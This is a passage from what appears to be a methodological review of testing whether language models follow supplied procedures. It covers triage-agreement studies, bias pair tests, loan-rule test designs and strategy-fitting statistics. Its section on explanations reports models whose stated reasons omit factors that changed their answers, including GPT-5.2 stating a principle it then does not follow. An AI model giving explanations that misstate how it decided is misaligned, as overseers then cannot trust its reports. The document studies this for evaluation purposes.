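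The 425 patients in the main test are spread almost evenly over the five levels. With that spread, a model that always answered 3 would have a kappa of 0, although it would never be more than two levels off. A model that answered 2 for everyone at levels 1 and 2, and 3 for everyone else, would have a kappa of 0.5, because its average squared difference would be 1.2, compared with 2.4 expected by chance. Yet it would be exactly right for only 40% of patients and would never use levels 1, 4 or 5.

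### Six models and five checkpoints

The 425 records come from a research database of emergency visits to a Boston hospital. In the first test, the model saw the full record, including the complaint, symptoms and vital signs. The reference answer was the level a triage nurse had assigned in the record.

For the second test, language models turned the records into conversations between a nurse and a patient, averaging about 20 turns. The six models had to give a triage level after the first four turns, in which the patient states the chief complaint (the main reason for coming), and again after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining turns. Each request contained the conversation so far but not the model's earlier answers. The models ran with reasoning mode turned off. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on 50 of the conversations, in which the model could either commit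 to a level at each checkpoint or wait for more of the conversation.

| Model | Full record | First four turns | Whole conversation | Free to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.215 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.195 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.295 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | 0.009 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.016 |
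| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.280 |

Agreement was much lower with conversations than with full records, and it did not improve after the opening turns. The two Qwen models clearly got worse as the conversation went on. For the other four, the change between the first and last checkpoints was within the margin of error.

Three clinicians also took the version of the test with the option to wait, using the same 50 conversations. They scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943, although the paper's abstract gives 0.929 as the highest. They tended to wait longer than the models, most of which usually committed after 25% or 50% of the remaining turns. Waiting longer would probably not have helped the models much, since none scored above 0.457 when given the whole conversation.

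Fifty conversations are too few to rank the models, but the gap between 0.295 and 0.887 is far too large to be chance. The two small models' scores near zero are odd, because both scored above 0.3 at every checkpoint when they had to answer. Requiring the models to answer on the same 50 conversations would show whether these patients were unusually hard or the option to wait changed how the models answered.

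Srirag and colleagues repeated the main test on 50 conversations written by two experienced clinicians. Results again did not clearly improve after the opening, but agreement on whole conversations was higher than in the main test, between 0.481 and 0.629. The two sets aren't strictly comparable because the patients are different, but the generated conversations may explain some of the shortfall in the main test.

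In the turns after the opening, Claude and GPT-5.5 also each identified more red flags (warning signs) in the generated conversations, with an average of 1.8 per level-5 patient compared with 0.8 in the clinicians' conversations. A model that applied step B strictly could rate these patients as more urgent than they are.

### Do the models anchor on the complaint?

Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint. Anchoring usually means relying too heavily on the first information one receives. To test this, they removed the opening four turns, moved them to the end, or shuffled the conversation. The table shows the range of changes in kappa across the six models:

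| Change to the conversation | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Opening removed | −0.206 to −0.026 | −0.089 to −0.010 |
| Opening moved to the end | same as removed | −0.034 to +0.013 |
| Turns shuffled | −0.253 to −0.092 | −0.025 to +0.018 |

At the early checkpoints, shuffling changes which turns the model receives as well as their order. The model has the same turns in a different order only at the last checkpoint, where shuffling has almost no effect. Moving the complaint to the end of the conversation also made little difference. Changes of about 0.02 may be noise, because GPT-5.5's score moved that much in two conditions that left its input at the first checkpoint unchanged.

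These results are evidence against anchoring in the usual sense, since the complaint had its effect even when it didn't come first. They are not conclusive, because kappa can stay the same while individual patients move to higher or lower triage levels. The share of patients whose level changed would be a better measure.

Another possibility is that the models rely on the complaint wherever it appears. Removing the opening lowered the final score by less than 0.09, so the remaining turns supported nearly the same agreement. When Srirag and colleagues asked the models to infer the complaint from those turns, the answers were fairly similar to the recorded complaints. Because the remaining turns still convey the complaint, the test can't show how well the models would do without it.

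The algorithm also partly requires early decisions. Srirag and colleagues explain that steps A and B depend on the complaint and the first vital signs, while later turns mainly help with steps C and D. About 40% of the patients are at levels 1 and 2, so a model that followed the algorithm could settle many cases early. The Emergency Nurses Association says that steps A and B may require a full set of vital signs and a focused assessment, so the clinicians didn't violate the algorithm by waiting.

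After four turns, the number of resources a patient needs is often unknown, and the algorithm has no branch for that, so the model has to guess. However, early decisions don't explain the models' low scores. Every model rated level-1 patients as less urgent than recorded at every checkpoint, although step A should identify these patients first. For patients at levels 3 to 5, agreement should have improved as the conversation revealed which tests and treatments they needed.

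A more direct test would keep the opening the same and change a later fact that determines the level. For the woman with leg pain, the nurse could measure a heart rate near the end of the conversation, 90 in one version and 110 in the other. If she needed two resources in both versions and nothing else changed, the prompt's rules would give level 3 for the first and level 2 for the second. A model that answered 3 both times would have failed to use the heart rate.

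### More confident, but no more accurate

As further evidence, Srirag and colleagues measured surprisal in the four models that anyone can download. Surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded level. A probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and 1% has 4.61. Between the first and last checkpoints, average surprisal rose by 0.74 to 1.82 nats, so the geometric mean of the probabilities fell by a factor of 2.1 to 6.2.

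They take this to mean that the models find the relevant facts but fail to integrate them, so the probabilities move in the wrong direction. A simpler explanation is that the models became more confident. Suppose a model is wrong about half the patients, and for those patients it lowers the probability of the recorded level from 1% to 0.1%. Average surprisal then rises by 1.15 nats, as much as it did for the smaller Gemma model, even though none of the model's answers change.

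The surprisal values also suggest overconfidence. Assigning a probability of 20% to each of the five triage levels would give a surprisal of 1.61 nats. All four models were above 2.2 nats from the first checkpoint, even though their answers agreed with the records better than chance. Gemma-4-31B had the best agreement in conversations but also the highest surprisal, which rose from 8.45 to 10.27 nats.

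On the clinicians' conversations, surprisal rose for three models and fell for the smaller Gemma. A model that grows more confident without giving better answers is still failing to use the evidence well. But this doesn't show that later turns made the models abandon correct triage levels, except perhaps for the Qwen models, whose agreement also fell.

### What the clinicians' scores settle

The clinicians closely matched the recorded levels while working from the same generated conversations, which suggests that the conversations kept the information needed to assign a level. The recorded levels are also unlikely to be mostly arbitrary, since the clinicians matched them without seeing them and were told not to discuss cases.

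The clinicians could score this high and still differ from the records by one level on many patients. If a clinician and the records both use the five levels equally often, the average squared difference expected by chance is 4. A kappa of 0.887 then means an average squared difference of 0.45, as would happen if 45% of patients were one level off and the rest matched exactly. The Emergency Nurses Association cites an accuracy of only 59% in studies of how people apply ESI. If all the errors were of one level, that accuracy would correspond to a kappa of about 0.90, with the levels again used equally often.

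The scores also don't show whether the models followed the algorithm. A model could apply all four steps in order and still disagree with the clinicians because it misjudged which patients were high-risk or what tests they would need. The clinicians had medical or nursing training, between three months and two years of experience in emergency departments, and a quick-reference guide to ESI.

### The prompt's rules and the hospital's labels

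Nurses, rather than a reference executor, assigned the labels in this study. They had the patient in front of them, and their rules differed from those in the prompt.

Step D is a clear case, because the official algorithm leaves the upgrade to the nurse's judgment. Under the 2023 handbook, nurses reassess the patient and consider abnormal vital signs in light of the patient's history and medication, then decide whether the patient needs a more urgent level. Gilboy, Tanabe and colleagues wrote "Consider uptriage to ESI 2" in *Emergency Severity Index, Version 4* (2005). A nurse who thought pain explained the heart rate of 110 could leave the woman with leg pain at level 3. A model that followed the prompt exactly would answer 2 and lose marks.

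The prompt also applies step D only to patients who need two or more resources, while the 2023 handbook applies it to levels 3, 4 and 5. A patient with a sore throat who needs one test and has a heart rate of 110 stays at level 4 under the prompt, but a nurse following the handbook would reconsider that level.

These differences matter for measuring adherence, but they can't explain the low scores. Even if a model moved every level-3 patient to level 2 and got everyone else right, its kappa would be about 0.95.

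Differences in how level 1 is defined could have a larger effect. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) used records from the same hospital but a different version of the ESI criteria, which lists stroke and trauma among the level-1 conditions. Srirag and colleagues' prompt reserves level 1 for patients who need an immediate lifesaving intervention, so a stable stroke patient could be level 1 under Zhang's criteria and level 2 under theirs. If the hospital's nurses used the broader rule, a model that followed the narrower one would rate many level-1 patients as less urgent than the nurses did.

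The conversation format is a less likely cause of that error. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) gave five other models short written summaries of records from the same database. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, assigned level 1 to 1.6% of patients, compared with 16.8% in the records, and put 78% of the patients recorded as level 1 at level 2. The prompt named ESI without giving its rules, so models make this error with or without the written algorithm.

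Counting resources also takes judgement, because the nurse has to use experience with similar patients to predict what a doctor will order. In one of the handbook's examples, a healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat is at level 4 because he needs a throat culture. According to a footnote, the same patient is at level 5 in a department that doesn't routinely take cultures. The prompt contains no information about the hospital's usual practice, so a model can't determine which level applies.

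On the generated conversations, the six models agreed with each other (an average kappa of 0.71 to 0.73) much more than they agreed with the records. Srirag and colleagues warn that combining the models' votes would reinforce their shared errors. The pattern could come from habits the models share from training. It could also arise if all six followed the rules in the prompt closely, since they would then agree with each other and differ from the records in the same places.

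### Prompts that changed more than one thing

All the main prompts contain the algorithm, so the study doesn't measure whether supplying it helped. Srirag and colleagues did compare ways of using it, including Plan-and-Solve, in which the model extracts the relevant facts, identifies the branch that applies and then carries it out. When the models were given the whole conversation, Plan-and-Solve lowered agreement for all six, for example from 0.346 to 0.263 for Claude.

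However, the Plan-and-Solve prompt adds a shorter version of the algorithm after the full one. The short version omits step D, and "requires multiple resources" leads directly to level 3. The woman with leg pain is at level 2 under the full version and apparently at level 3 under the short one, though a further instruction to choose the most urgent level that fits might lead a model back to 2. The lower scores could come from the planning, the conflicting rules or both.

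Switching on the models' own reasoning is a cleaner comparison because it leaves the prompt unchanged. Reasoning also lowered agreement on whole conversations for all six models, by 0.02 to 0.10. This is surprising, given how much it helped with running sums and program execution. Reasoning may have made the models worse at interpreting the conversations, or made them apply the prompt's rules more strictly than the nurses applied theirs. In the second case, the models would follow the prompt more closely but agree less with the records.

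Young and Matthews also found that agreement fell for all five models when they asked for step-by-step reasoning. For Gemini 3 Flash, it dropped from 0.598 to 0.006. Agreement that close to zero could be due to an error in extracting answers from the longer responses, which is worth ruling out.

### Changing details that should not matter

Researchers can avoid relying on human labels by giving the model two descriptions of the same patient that differ only in an irrelevant detail. If the model assigns them different triage levels, at least one must be wrong, and the researchers don't need to know which.

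Zhang did this with GPT-4o-mini, 220 patient records and 32 kinds of background detail, such as insurance, housing and how the patient arrived. Each detail had a favorable and an unfavorable version. For example, the patient either "has comprehensive private insurance coverage" or is uninsured and has put off care because of the cost. For 24 of the 32 details, the average triage level differed significantly between the two versions. Chance alone would produce one or two such differences.

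The weak point is that several of the supposedly irrelevant details could reasonably affect triage, even though Zhang removed some clinical information from the sentences. One patient left the hospital within the past two weeks, and another is afraid of a partner after recent conflict at home. Even the uninsured patient's delay could have given an illness time to get worse. For these patients, a different level may be a correct use of step B.

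Some details shifted the triage level in the same direction whether they were favorable or unfavorable. Zhang interprets this as the model reacting to words without understanding them. Adding any sentence about the patient's life could also have this effect. Testing a control sentence with no possible medical meaning, such as one about the color of the patient's coat, would help distinguish the two explanations.

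Young and Matthews used a much larger set of 9,346 pairs in which only the patient's gender and first name differed. They excluded conditions specific to one sex. The second column of the table shows how often the two versions got different levels. The third column shows how often this happened after Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from both versions. The last column uses the results with names included, and gives the number of pairs in which the woman was rated less urgent than the man for each pair in which she was rated more urgent.

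| Model | Different levels, gender swapped | Different levels, details removed | Woman less urgent : man less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Young and Matthews interpret rates above 5% as more than random variation. They measured random variation directly only for Gemini, by running 500 cases twice, and its answers differed in 0.4% of them. The third column gives a rough measure of random variation for every model, because the two versions of a patient should be identical once the name, age and gender are removed. The measure is rough because removing the age may make some cases less clear.

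By this measure, Nemotron's 43.8% is no evidence of gender bias, since the model gave different levels even more often to texts that should be identical. DeepSeek's 12.0% is no higher than its random variation either, but the model rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man, and random variation would not favor one gender so strongly. The ratio fell to 1.00 when the details were removed.

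These pairs test whether irrelevant details affect the triage level. A model that gave every patient level 3 would pass them all. The leg-pain pair with heart rates of 90 and 110 tests whether the model changes the level when a relevant detail changes.

### Letting a program follow the tree

In another design, a program, not the model, follows the algorithm. *SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) has the model answer one narrow question at a time with "yes", "no" or "unknown", and the program uses each answer to choose the next question. The program always takes the branch that matches the answer, so every wrong decision comes from a wrong answer or from the tree itself.

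Their main test has 8,276 non-medical cases in which someone asks whether a written rule applies to them, such as a rule about ordering a tax-credit form. With the tree, a commercial model called JEV was right in 67.70% of cases, using about three questions per case. When asked directly for the decision, it was right in 68.23%. Splitting up the decision didn't improve accuracy, but it left a record of each answer.

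That record makes errors easier to find. In another test that sorted bank customers' messages by topic, 542 of the first tree's 553 wrong decisions included at least one answer that differed from the reference answer. A third test used an advertising rule with an exception for products aimed at children's growth. When Gao and colleagues asked about the whole rule at once, JEV wrongly flagged 24 of 65 listings. When they asked about the claim and the exception separately, it wrongly flagged five but missed three real violations it had caught before.

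A program built the main tree from JEV's answers to thousands of earlier cases, rather than from a supplied procedure, by choosing the questions that best separated the decisions. A tree built in the same way for a different model was right in only 47.87% of cases when JEV answered its questions. The two models answered the questions very differently. On one question, the other model answered "yes" in 199 of 5,243 cases and never "unknown", while JEV answered "yes" in 2,156 and "unknown" in 1,244.

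A hospital can't rebuild its triage algorithm for each model. If two models interpret "high-risk" differently, they will send different patients to level 2 even when a program ensures that both follow the same branches. Gao and colleagues' result suggests that such differences can be large.

Researchers could use the same division of labor to separate judgement from execution in triage. They would ask a model whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention, whether the situation is high-risk, how many resources the patient will need and what the vital signs are. A program would apply steps A to D to those answers, and the researchers would compare the result with the level the same model gives with the whole algorithm in its prompt. If the model counts two resources, reports a heart rate of 110 and still answers level 3, it has failed to apply step D as written, regardless of the level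 the nurse chose. If the program's and model's levels match but differ from the nurse's, the model may have judged the patient differently, or the nurse may have used a different rule.

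## What the cases share and how to read a systematic deviation

In each of the seven cases, the models' answers differed from the reference answers, and something other than an inability to follow procedures could explain the difference.

| Case | What the prompt supplied | Source of the reference answer | Main deviation | Strongest rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic procedures | Every step | Program | Accuracy falls as steps are added | Longer text, awkward numbers and missing answers | Missing: length of text varied separately from number of steps |
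| Running sums | Word values and the rule for updating the total | Program | More errors after earlier errors | Old errors carried forward | Run: edited histories. Missing: a correct last total after planted errors |
| Tower of Hanoi | Pseudocode for the solution | Program that checks each move | Collapse at about 8 disks, with or without the pseudocode | Small error rates adding up over hundreds of moves | Run: no pseudocode, and single moves from given positions |
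| Addition and sorting | Worked examples, instructions or code | Program | Accuracy depends on wording and names | A familiar method replaces the supplied one | Run: examples of equal length. Missing: a consistent wrong rule for addition |
| Repeated bets | The name of the UCB rule, or its values | UCB formula | Untried arms avoided | Incomplete instructions, and one habit counted many times | Missing: the full formula with a fixed set of histories |
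| Coin flips | Target odds and the name of the method | Probability theory | Wrong shares of 1s and 0s | No random number to use | Run: no outside coin. Missing: a supplied random number with a rule for using it |
| Triage | Four-step algorithm | Nurses' decisions | Low agreement, with the most urgent patients rated too low | The nurses used different rules | Missing: no algorithm, and a program that applies the steps |

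Some of these deviations recur in one direction, such as avoiding untried arms or rating urgent patients too low. Others may be scattered. Accuracy falls on long arithmetic procedures, for example, but the wrong numbers could be too high as often as too low. Researchers can compare errors that recur in one direction with the answers a rival rule would give, which is much harder to do with scattered mistakes.

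### Six versions of one test

None of the studies behind the table ran all the controls needed to choose between the explanations. For the three-line loan rule, a full set would use the same applications in six versions of the test:

1. No procedure: the prompt contains only the application and asks for a decision.
2. Supplied procedure: the loan rule comes before the application.
3. Irrelevant text: a passage as long as the rule, perhaps about the bank's branches, takes its place.
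4. Wrong procedure: line 3 of the rule requires 24 months in the current job instead of 12.
5. Correct intermediate states: the prompt contains the rule and also the correct total of the payments, or the correct ratio.
6. Execution by code: the model lists the payments, the income and the months in the job, and a program applies the rule to them.

Each comparison answers a different question and depends on a different assumption:

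| Comparison | What a difference identifies | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied procedure and no procedure | The total effect of adding the rule | The task makes sense without the rule |
| Supplied procedure and irrelevant text | The effect of the rule's content, apart from its length | The irrelevant text neither helps nor distracts |
| Supplied and wrong procedure | Whether the answers depend on what the rule requires | Both rules are equally clear and equally hard to apply |
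| With and without correct intermediate states | Errors made before that point and carried forward | The model uses the supplied values, and they replace only the work in question |
| The model's own execution and code | Errors in applying the rule | The model reads the application the same way in both versions |

Without the rule, the model can only guess how this bank decides, so its score measures how often general ideas about lending lead to the bank's decision. If that score is 90%, supplying the rule can add at most ten percentage points, and a small gain is not evidence that the model ignored the rule.

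The irrelevant passage can itself lower accuracy, which would make the real rule look more helpful than it is. Serval, for example, used irrelevant text to make a model lose count. Comparing accuracy with the irrelevant passage to accuracy with no procedure shows how much the passage lowers it.

A wrong procedure is useful only if following it leads to a particular answer. The 24-month rule meets this condition, but the altered digits in Zhou and colleagues' addition examples did not. An applicant with a ratio of 0.38, 14 months in her job and no missed payments gets "approve" under the real 12-month rule and "reject" under the altered one. A model that changes its answer along with the rule must be using line 3. The bank's rule also suits this control better than addition does, because 24 months is as plausible as 12, whereas a model may notice an arithmetic mistake and correct it.

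Supplying intermediate states works best when researchers add one value at a time. A model given the ratio of 0.38 doesn't have to decide whether rent counts, add the payments or divide by income. If its errors then disappear, any of those three steps could have been the cause. Researchers can instead start with only a list of the payments that count, then supply the total, then the ratio. The value that makes the errors disappear shows which part of line 1 went wrong.

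The code version has a similar weakness. A model may read the application more carefully when it only has to list payments than when it also has to make a decision. If the model wrote out its working in the second version, researchers can check this by comparing the list with the payments in that working.

### A habit that scores 90%

Suppose a model's habit is to reject anyone who missed a payment last year and approve everyone else. Testers give it the bank's rule and 100 applications. The habit and the rule lead to the same decision on 90 of them. The other ten are diagnostic inputs. Here is how three imaginary models would score:

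| Model | 90 shared inputs | 10 diagnostic inputs | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the habit | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| Follows the rule but slips on one input in ten | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Follows the rule without slips | 90 | 10 | 100% |

The first two models have the same adherence, although one never used the rule and the other always did. Only the diagnostic inputs distinguish them clearly. A bank needs a sample of ordinary applications to find out how often the model will make the right decision. Such a sample contains far too few diagnostic inputs for researchers to tell which rule the model uses.

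An input is diagnostic only between rules that give different answers for it. The applicant from the first section missed a payment, and counting her rent would put her over the limit. Only the bank's rule approves her, so her case distinguishes that rule from the habit and from the rule with rent wrongly included. It doesn't distinguish the two wrong methods from each other, because both reject her. If she hadn't missed a payment, the habit would approve her and a model that counts rent would still reject her, so her case would distinguish the two.

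The model's answers without the procedure show what its habit is. The inputs on which those answers differ from the rule's are good candidates for a diagnostic set. Some answers will differ only by chance, though, and the model would match the rule on a second try whatever the prompt contained. Rerunning the no-procedure version on the selected inputs prevents that chance improvement from counting as an effect of the rule.

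Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found the same kind of gap in research on whether models can detect changes to their internal states. In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, researchers sometimes added a pattern of activity for a concept to a model's internal activity, and the model reported whether anyone had interfered. Because every trial was either normal or altered in this way, "something altered my internal activity" and "my current state is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. Accuracy therefore couldn't show which one the reports depended on.

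Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept and nobody touched its internal activity. Four downloadable models often reported interference on these trials, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two cases. The models' reports seem to depend on something being unusual. The Anthropic models from the original experiment weren't available for this test and might have done better.

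### Comparing rules while allowing for slips

Real results are rarely as clean as those of the imaginary models. Psychologists have the same problem when they try to infer from people's choices which rule those people used. *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically* (Glöckner, 2009) describes a standard solution that Bröder and Schiffer introduced in 2003. Researchers write down what each candidate rule predicts for every input, assume that a person using the rule makes errors at a constant rate, and calculate how probable the observed answers are under each rule.

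With two possible answers, the probability of a particular set of answers is

*L* = (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup> × *ε*<sup>*n* − *m*</sup>,

where *n* is the number of inputs, *m* is the number of answers that match the rule, and *ε* is the slip rate. The best estimate of *ε* is the share of answers that don't match.

Suppose a model gives the expected decision on 84 of the 90 shared loan applications. On the ten diagnostic ones, it gives the bank's answer three times and the habit's answer seven times. The formula favors the habit by about 4,400 to 1, even though the totals are close, with 91 answers matching the habit and 87 matching the bank's rule. The six errors on shared applications count equally against both rules, so only the diagnostic applications distinguish them.

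Glöckner illustrates the method with ten choices, of which eight match one strategy and six match another. He gives likelihoods of 0.30 and 0.25, but these are the probabilities of getting exactly eight or exactly six matches, and comparing them makes the strategies look closer than they are. The ten particular choices are 5.6 times as probable under the first strategy as under the second. His full method groups the inputs by type, and both calculations then give the same ratio.

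Counting matches can favor the wrong rule if one of the rules leaves some answers to chance. Suppose a rule for choosing between two arms gives a tie on 20 of 100 inputs. A player who follows it perfectly and guesses on the ties will match a fixed answer key about 90 times. Another rule that predicts a choice on every input might match the same player's answers 91 times. Yet the player's choices match the first rule on all 80 inputs where it predicts one, and depart from the second rule on nine. Glöckner sets the slip rate to 50% on inputs where a rule predicts a guess, and with that correction the rule with ties fits the player's answers much better.

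The rule that fits best can still describe the model poorly. In the loan example, the model slips on 6 of 90 shared inputs, or 6.7%. If it used only the habit and slipped at that rate, it would give the bank's answer on three or more of the ten diagnostic inputs only 2.5% of the time. Perhaps the model sometimes uses the habit and sometimes the bank's rule.

*A shift in strategy or “error”?* (Davis-Stober and Brown, 2011) presents a way to test this possibility by comparing three accounts of a person's choices: a single strategy with a slip rate of at most 3%, a single strategy with a slip rate of at most 20%, and switching between strategies without slips. The method penalizes accounts that could fit almost any data. When Davis-Stober and Brown applied it to an existing set of choices, a single strategy with slips fitted some people best and switching fitted others best. Switching alone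 can't explain the loan example, because the habit and the rule agree on the 90 shared inputs and the model still got six of them wrong. An account that combines switching with slips would fit, and Davis-Stober and Brown note that their method allows one.

They set the limits on slips before looking at the data. This precaution matters for language models too, because without a limit below 50%, researchers could attribute nearly any set of answers to a favored rule and call the rest noise.

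The assumption that slips are equally likely on every input is the least realistic one for language models, which make more errors on longer procedures and on certain hard steps. If the diagnostic applications have ratios close to 0.40, a small error in division will change the decision more often there than on the shared applications. A model that follows the rule but divides badly could then appear to be using the habit. Matching the two sets for difficulty reduces this risk. Checking whether the wrong answers coincide with errors in the model's written working also helps.

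### How many inputs, and how many repeats

Ten diagnostic inputs are enough to expose a model that uses only the habit, but too few to show that a model reliably follows the rule. A model that gets all ten right could still follow the rule on as few as 74% of such inputs, at the 95% confidence level. A perfect score on 100 inputs raises that lower limit to 97%. A score of 50% has a margin of error of about 31 points with ten inputs and ten points with 100.

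Running every version of the test on the same inputs makes comparisons more precise. Suppose a model gets 130 of 200 diagnostic inputs right with the supplied rule and 110 right with irrelevant text. If the scores are treated as two separate samples, chance alone would produce a difference of at least ten points about 4% of the time. Now suppose the model got 35 inputs right only with the rule and 15 right only with the irrelevant text, while the other 150 had the same result both times. If the rule made no difference, those 50 changes should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 would occur only about 0.7% of the time. Comparing the results input by input therefore gives much stronger evidence from the same answers.

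Repeating a prompt is useful for a different purpose. It shows how much a model's answer varies from run to run, but it says little about other inputs. If a model answers 20 applications 50 times each, the testers have 1,000 answers but only 20 applications. With *k* inputs, *r* repeats and a correlation of *ρ* between answers to the same input, the equivalent number of independent answers is

*kr* / (1 + (*r* − 1)*ρ*).

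If the correlation between repeats is 0.5, the effective sample size is 39. At temperature 0, where repeats are nearly identical, it is close to 20. Once a few repeats have shown how much the answers vary, adding new inputs is more useful than running more repeats.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper on models' explanations, that researchers should measure sensitivity to wording separately from run-to-run variation. Removing a comma can change a model's answer. Running one prompt a hundred times would not reveal this, but testing five paraphrases of the loan rule might.

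The order of the options can also matter. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios labeled A and B. In some trials the two portfolios were identical, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always chose the same label when asked repeatedly. They therefore showed each pair twice, swapping the labels the second time. For models whose developers don't reveal the internal scores for each label, they mostly used 20 to 50 queries per choice, each in a separate session.

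Researchers can remove the effect of position by swapping the labels. Suppose a model's internal score for A is 2 points higher because of its position, and the better portfolio gets 1 extra point. A leads by 3 points when it is the better portfolio and by 1 when it is the worse one. Half the difference between these leads is 1 point, which is the model's preference for the better portfolio without the position effect. In the loan test, half the prompts could use "approve or reject" and the other half "reject or approve".

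### Matching answers by another route

A perfect score on the diagnostic inputs rules out the habits those inputs were designed to detect. It doesn't show that the model carried out the supplied steps, because different procedures can give the same answer on every input.

Glöckner gives an example in which people choose between two products with the help of four advisers. A simple strategy called take-the-best follows the most reliable adviser who favors one product over the other. Another strategy gives each adviser a weight and adds up the weights of the advisers who favor each product. If the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, both strategies always choose the same product, since each weight is larger than all the smaller ones together. A person's choices therefore can't show which strategy they used, however many there are. Glöckner concludes that counts of people who use the simple strategy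 are upper limits on the true number.

His solution is to also compare decision times and confidence ratings, because the strategies differ in how long each choice should take and how confident people should be. For a language model, researchers could use the probability it gives to its answer or the length of its written reasoning, as La Malfa and colleagues did with sorting. Length is indirect evidence, because a model can write many steps that don't affect its answer.

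Intermediate results are more informative when they differ between procedures, as they do for bubble sort and insertion sort. For the loan rule, researchers could ask for the ratio as well as the decision. A model that gives 0.38 and "approve" has probably calculated the ratio, but it could still have based the decision on the missed payment and produced the number separately. To test whether the decision depends on the ratio, researchers can change only the payments so that the ratio rises to 0.42.

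### What explanations add

An explanation is useful here if it predicts what the model will do on other inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
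2. A second model, the predictor, receives the question and the answer but not the explanation. It predicts the first model's answer to a similar question that differs in at most two features, such as the patient's age.
3. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation.
4. The first model answers the similar question, which shows whether the predictions were right.

Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five predictors. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

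gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 78%, the gain is 8 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 27%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

The explanations were therefore informative but far from complete. Between 5% and 15% were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that its principle was not to take active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve.

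A model's own explanations also helped predict its behavior more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to information about themselves that other models lack. A weaker interpretation that also fits is that a model's general associations, such as one between age and heart disease, can shape both its answers and its explanations, even if the explanation doesn't report how the model reached a particular answer. Another model with different associations would explain the same answer differently, so its explanation would be less useful for predicting the first model's behavior. Which interpretation is right hardly matters for predicting behavior, but it matters for deciding whether the model carried out a supplied procedure.

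A more demanding test checks whether explanations mention a factor known to have changed the answer. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, insert a word or phrase into a question. They record whether the answer changes and whether the new explanation mentions the insertion, then calculate the correlation between the two over about 2,000 examples. A model that mentioned every insertion would get no credit, because its mentions would not depend on whether the insertion changed the answer.

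Before training, the correlation was near zero for the two models tested, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Reinforcement learning that rewarded mentioning an insertion only when it had changed the answer raised the correlation to as much as 0.664. Another kind of training made the models good at answering yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision, but their explanations still didn't mention the influential words. An explanation that leaves out a missed payment is therefore weak evidence that the missed payment had no effect.

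Asking for an explanation may also change the answer, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out. Researchers can check this by comparing answers with and without the request.

In a test of a supplied procedure, a model's explanations are most useful for finding rival rules to test. If the model writes that it rejected an applicant because of a missed payment, researchers can remove the missed payment and see whether the decision changes. If it writes that the ratio is 0.405, they can lower the car payment by 50, which would bring the model's own total under the limit. An accurate restatement of the bank's rule is much less useful, since the model can copy it from the prompt.

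### Rules that training has installed

Copying is not a problem when the rule is never written down. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 imaginary decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. For each one, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, which set how much features such as ceiling height counted. The training data contained 5,000 choices based on these weights, but not the weights themselves.

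They then estimated the weights each model was using from its choices between new options. These estimates correlated strongly with the intended weights (0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini). They also asked the models how heavily each feature counted, using separate conversations so that the models couldn't look back at their choices. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. As a control, the same models were tested before training, and the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about condos can't explain much of the accuracy. Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 when the models were tested on other decision-makers.

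Even so, Plunkett and colleagues write that they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training on the choices may also have taught the models to describe the preferences correctly without examining how they make the choices.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) show that a model can use weights it can't report. They repeated the training with Qwen3-32B and tested the model at different points. At one point, the weights estimated from its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported correlated at only about 0.25 with the estimated ones. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never practiced reporting. A wrong explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model isn't using a rule.

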